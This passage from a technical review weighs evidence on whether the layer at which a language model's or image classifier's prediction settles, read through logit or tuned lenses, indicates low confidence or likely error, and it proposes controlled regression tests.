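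Prediction depth uses only the ranking of the answers, but it too depends on preference strength. Suppose the logit gap between two options starts at zero and changes at random from layer to layer. The answer settles when the gap changes sign for the last time. With many layers, the probability that this has happened by a fraction u of the way through the network is

2Φ(x √(u / (1 − u))) − 1

where x is the size of the final gap in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By the halfway point, an answer with a final gap of 2 has settled 95% of the time, compared with 38% for a final gap of 0.5. Late settling therefore goes with a weak preference even when the layers contain no evidence about the right answer.

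A measure based on distance from the final distribution can have the opposite bias. If an early layer gives two options 0.5 each, its distribution is 0.007 bits from a final distribution of 0.60 and 0.40, but 0.21 bits from one of 0.95 and 0.05. An unsure answer can therefore settle early because the early distribution is already close to the final one. A correlation between settling depth and final probability, in either direction, may come from the formula used to measure settling.

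### Early settling in image classifiers

Baldock and colleagues trained three kinds of network on four sets of small images. Predictions for typical images of a class settled in early layers, while predictions for confusing or mislabelled images settled in later ones. On images left out of training, predictions that settled in earlier layers were more often correct.

They also trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of the data, and checked how often the networks agreed on images they had not seen. Images with a low average depth got the same answer from nearly every network. This held even when the most common answer was wrong, so networks can settle early on an error that they make repeatedly. In a separate test, the depth in one network predicted how much 24 others agreed with each other.

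Prediction depth in these classifiers is therefore closely related to preference strength. In support of this, Baldock and colleagues found that when they reduced a network's output margin (the gap between its leading class and the runner-up), its predictions settled only in the last layers. Depth also reflects image difficulty, because predictions for the same images tended to settle late in networks with different starting weights and different architectures. Either preference strength or difficulty could explain the link between depth and accuracy.

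### Similar trajectories for right and wrong answers

The most direct test on language models found little difference in when they seemed to settle on right and wrong answers. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the tuned lens on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and 11 multiple-choice datasets. They tracked the probability of the model's final letter choice across the layers and averaged it separately for right and wrong answers. In each model, both averages rose abruptly at about the same layers, though the average for wrong answers ended lower.

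The researchers conclude that uncertainty has little effect on when a model decides, but their correlations between prediction depth and error offer more support for a link than this conclusion suggests. Wrong answers settled later than correct ones in 81 of 85 combinations of model and dataset, counting two or three versions of some datasets. The median correlation was about 0.25. If depths were normally distributed and the model was right 60% of the time, that would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65, which is in the range the previous section reported for trace length in reasoning models. Depth is therefore somewhat related to error, but the comparison doesn't separate confidence from difficulty.

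Answer letters may also have obscured differences in when the model chose its answer. Wong and colleagues found that other models can choose an option by its content in the middle layers and attach the letter later. If a model always attaches the letter at the same layers, the letter's probability will jump there whether the model chose the option early or late.

Kim and colleagues suggest that more capable models may adapt their processing to uncertainty. They compared datasets and found that the difference in depth between wrong and right answers was larger where a model did better, after adjusting for chance. The trend was significant in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and narrowly missed significance in the instruction-tuned Llama (p = 0.06). The two largest models showed no significant trend, the opposite of what one would expect if the effect grew with capability.

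Lucky guesses could produce the trend on their own. Suppose a model has learned the answers to some questions, guesses among four options on the rest, and always settles later when it guesses. If it has learned 20% of the answers, it gets 40% right, and half of those are guesses. The gap in average depth between wrong and right answers is then only half the true difference between guessed and learned answers. If it has learned 80%, only 6% of its right answers are guesses, and the gap is 94% of the true difference. The gap nearly doubles, although the model processes both kinds of question as before.

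### More late-settling tokens, higher accuracy

Responses with a higher deep-thinking ratio, the share of tokens that settle late, were more often correct. Chen and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each question in three mathematics competitions and GPQA-Diamond, using eight reasoning models or settings. They sorted the responses into five equal groups by their ratio and correlated it with the groups' accuracy. The average correlation was +0.687, and it was positive in 30 of 32 cases. Treating late settling as a warning would therefore have flagged the better responses.

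The ratio also had a higher average correlation than the confidence scores it was compared with, the best of which averaged 0.605. But it beat that score in only 20 of the 32 cases. Correlations over five group averages can make a weak relationship look strong. If accuracy rises from 50% to 54% in equal steps across five evenly spaced groups, the correlation is 1, but the AUROC for the groups is only about 0.52.

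Question difficulty may account for part of the relationship, because each group mixes responses to different questions. The kind of text also matters, because common words tend to settle early. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while the results of calculations and the final answer settled late. The answer "13" settled earlier after its first appearance. A response that is mostly equations could therefore have a higher ratio than one with a lot of commentary, even if the model did the same calculations in both, so an analyst would need to compare the same kind of token across responses.

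Chen and colleagues then used the ratio to choose between responses to the same question. Voting among the responses with the highest ratios did as well as an ordinary vote or better, with about half the computation. This is a more relevant test because difficulty is the same for all the responses. But it shows that the ratio itself helps only if the selected responses do better than an equally large random selection, because removing some responses often changes the result of a vote very little.

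These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, who measured the depth of a single answer token. A response may contain many late-settling tokens because the model is calculating, but its final answer may be easy to predict from that calculation.

Lu and colleagues tested their refinement area against difficulty instead of correctness, comparing an easy and a hard dataset in each of four subjects across eight models. The area was larger for the hard dataset in nearly every comparison. For Qwen2.5-7B on programming tasks, it rose from 1.78 to 3.05. For each model, they reported results using the number of extra decoding layers that gave the largest difference, which exaggerates the effect somewhat. The datasets also differ in the kind of text they require, so the comparison can't isolate effort, and it gives little evidence about which answers are wrong.

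Lu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment gives a reason not to treat a small area as high confidence. After further training on related datasets, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had a smaller total area on every test dataset, but their accuracy fell in nearly every case. Llama3-8B, for example, went from 52% to 24% on the easier mathematics problems. They call this "blind confidence". The total adds up the areas of all the tokens, so some of the drop came from shorter outputs. On mathematics and code, Qwen2.5-7B's area per token increased.

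### Using the whole path

A single depth discards most of what happens across the layers. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, tried to use more of it. They recorded the vector that each layer's feed-forward block adds to the hidden state just before the answer, and treated the running total as a path. Eleven features describe the path's shape at each layer, two of them numerically identical. One is coherence,

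coherence at layer ℓ = ‖m_1 + … + m_ℓ‖ / (‖m_1‖ + … + ‖m_ℓ‖)

where m_k is the vector from layer k. It equals 1 if all the vectors point the same way, and is close to 0 if they cancel out. Other features measure how large each update is, and whether it points towards the path's endpoint.

For each of nine models and five datasets, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict errors from these features and the probability of the chosen answer. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve on new questions. The regression did better than the answer's probability alone in 41 of 45 cases, and a version using only the features did so in 35. The improvement was largest where the probability worked worst. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, the area fell from 0.505 to 0.287, while for Qwen2.5-14B it fell only from 0.111 to 0.109.

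This is good evidence that the layers contain information about errors that the top probability lacks. Fitting a logistic regression to the top probability alone would normally leave its ranking, and hence the area, unchanged, so the comparison is fairer than it may seem. But the regression on path features could also learn which topics or answer letters a model tends to get wrong. A regression trained on the probabilities of all four letters would be a stronger baseline.

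The results don't support a general rule that late settling means doubt. Eusebi and colleagues compared a right and a wrong answer by Qwen2.5-14B, each with a probability of about 0.97. The wrong answer aligned with its final direction in the early layers, while the right one did not. Across whole datasets, errors on a summarisation task tended to involve unusually large updates near the end, while errors on a reading task involved sideways movement in the middle layers. The researchers had to train a separate regression for each model and task. In early tests on a dataset left out of training, the method outperformed the answer's probability in only some cases.

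In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues tracked the cosine similarity between each layer's hidden state and the final layer's. In their examples, confident answers stabilised at earlier layers. Their score, which required no training on errors, had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on several tasks. On school mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC was 0.714, against 0.603 for semantic entropy.

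Half of that score measures how stable the similarity is before the curve's sharpest bend. The other half is the average slope after the bend, which simplifies to

(1 − s_τ) / (L − τ)

where τ is the layer of the bend and s_τ the similarity there. In a 32-layer model, a state that reaches a similarity of 0.8 at layer 16 scores 0.0125 on this half. One that is still at 0.4 at layer 28 scores 0.15, and counts as more confident, although it converged much later. The score's success is therefore evidence that the shape of the path is useful, but not that early settling is.

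### Does depth add to the final distribution?

Since settling depth and final probability are linked, a correlation between depth and error may add no information beyond the final output. Hu and colleagues ran a suitable test on 18 language models and two vision models, though they used human behaviour as the outcome. They first fitted a regression on four summaries of the final layer: the entropy, the rank and log-probability of the correct answer, and its log-probability relative to a rival answer. They then added one measure of change across layers and compared the two regressions using a Bayes factor, which weighs better fit against extra complexity.

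The human data included accuracy, response times, and finer signs of hesitation such as backspacing and detours in mouse movements. The layer measure improved the prediction in many combinations of model, task and outcome. It also helped when the researchers replaced the four summaries of the final layer with summaries of a middle layer.

The experiment shows that the way a prediction develops across the layers can contain information about an item that those four summaries lack. But the measures were used to predict how people handled the item, not whether the model was right, so a measure that only tracked which items are hard for both people and models would also succeed. Many of the measures also require the correct answer, as does the layer count described earlier. The four summaries don't describe the whole output distribution, so the layer measures may have picked up information that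 a fuller description would have included.

To test settling depth as a measure of confidence, an analyst can keep the design and change the outcome:

log-odds of a correct answer = α + Σ_k β_k log p_k + γ c

Here p_k is the final probability of the k-th most probable option and c is the settling depth. If late settling indicates low confidence that the output doesn't already show, γ should be negative and adding c should improve predictions on new questions.

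Difficulty needs a separate control. Repeated sampling can't vary the settling depth of a single-token answer, so the analyst can instead reword each question or reorder its options, run the model on each version, and give every question its own intercept. A negative γ would then mean that the model tends to settle later on the versions of a question that it gets wrong.

### Confidence can change after the answer has settled

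Even when settling depth is measured well, it may not reflect the layers where the model adjusts its probabilities. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, applied the logit lens to every layer of Phi-2 on MMLU questions. Accuracy was close to chance until layer 22 and stopped rising at about layer 26. Calibration error rose until about layer 28, then fell over the remaining layers, while accuracy barely changed. Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B showed similar patterns.

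The researchers also averaged the direction in which the hidden state moved over the last three layers of Phi-2. Adding a small amount of this direction to the hidden state lowered calibration error without reducing accuracy. A direction calculated from humanities questions worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but it didn't carry over to Mistral or Llama-2.

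If top answers settle before this correction, prediction depth can't reflect it. For example, two answers could both settle at layer 24 but finish with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60. A distance-based depth includes the correction, but counts it as further processing of the answer. Suppose there are two options, and a layer gives the eventual answer a probability of 0.99 while the final distribution gives it 0.60. The two distributions are 0.21 bits apart, so under a threshold of 0.1 the answer would count as unsettled at that layer, even though the same option led throughout. An analyst should therefore record both the layer where the top answer stops changing and the layer where its probability stops changing.

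The stable accuracy in Joshi and colleagues' result doesn't prove that individual answers had stopped changing, since some can become right while others become wrong. The overconfidence at layer 28 may come partly from the logit lens, so the tuned lens might show less of it. The pattern was clearest on tests of knowledge. On reasoning tasks, accuracy rose gradually through the layers, so the researchers could not easily separate the correction of overconfidence from improvements in the answers.

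### How the lens and the threshold change the result

With the logit lens, most tokens may appear to settle late regardless of confidence. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) reports late settling in most of six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. If nearly all settling depths fall in the last few layers, many tokens will tie, leaving few differences in depth for an AUROC to rank.

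Lu and colleagues found that for models such as Qwen, the logit lens produced meaningful words only at the last layer. When they ran the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B through five more layers before decoding, recognisable words appeared much earlier. An analyst could therefore conclude from the same hidden states that the model settles at the end or well before it, depending on the decoding method. The earlier estimate may be misleading, though, because the extra layers may do some of the processing that the analyst wants to locate.

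For a single token, the distance between each layer's distribution and the final one can also rise and fall erratically. Bu and colleagues started with this measure but switched to comparing hidden states for that reason. The distance can drop below a threshold many layers before it stays below it, as in the Illinois example.

Hu and colleagues repeated their analysis with the tuned lens on the models that had one and got similar results, so the choice of lens doesn't always change the conclusion. An analyst can make the same check, using thresholds chosen before looking at which answers were correct. The relationship between settling depth and error should keep the same sign across lenses and thresholds. Reporting the share of tokens that settle only at the last layer also helps. Dividing settling depth by the number of layers puts different models on a common scale, but it doesn't correct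 for a lens that decodes one model's middle layers better than another's.
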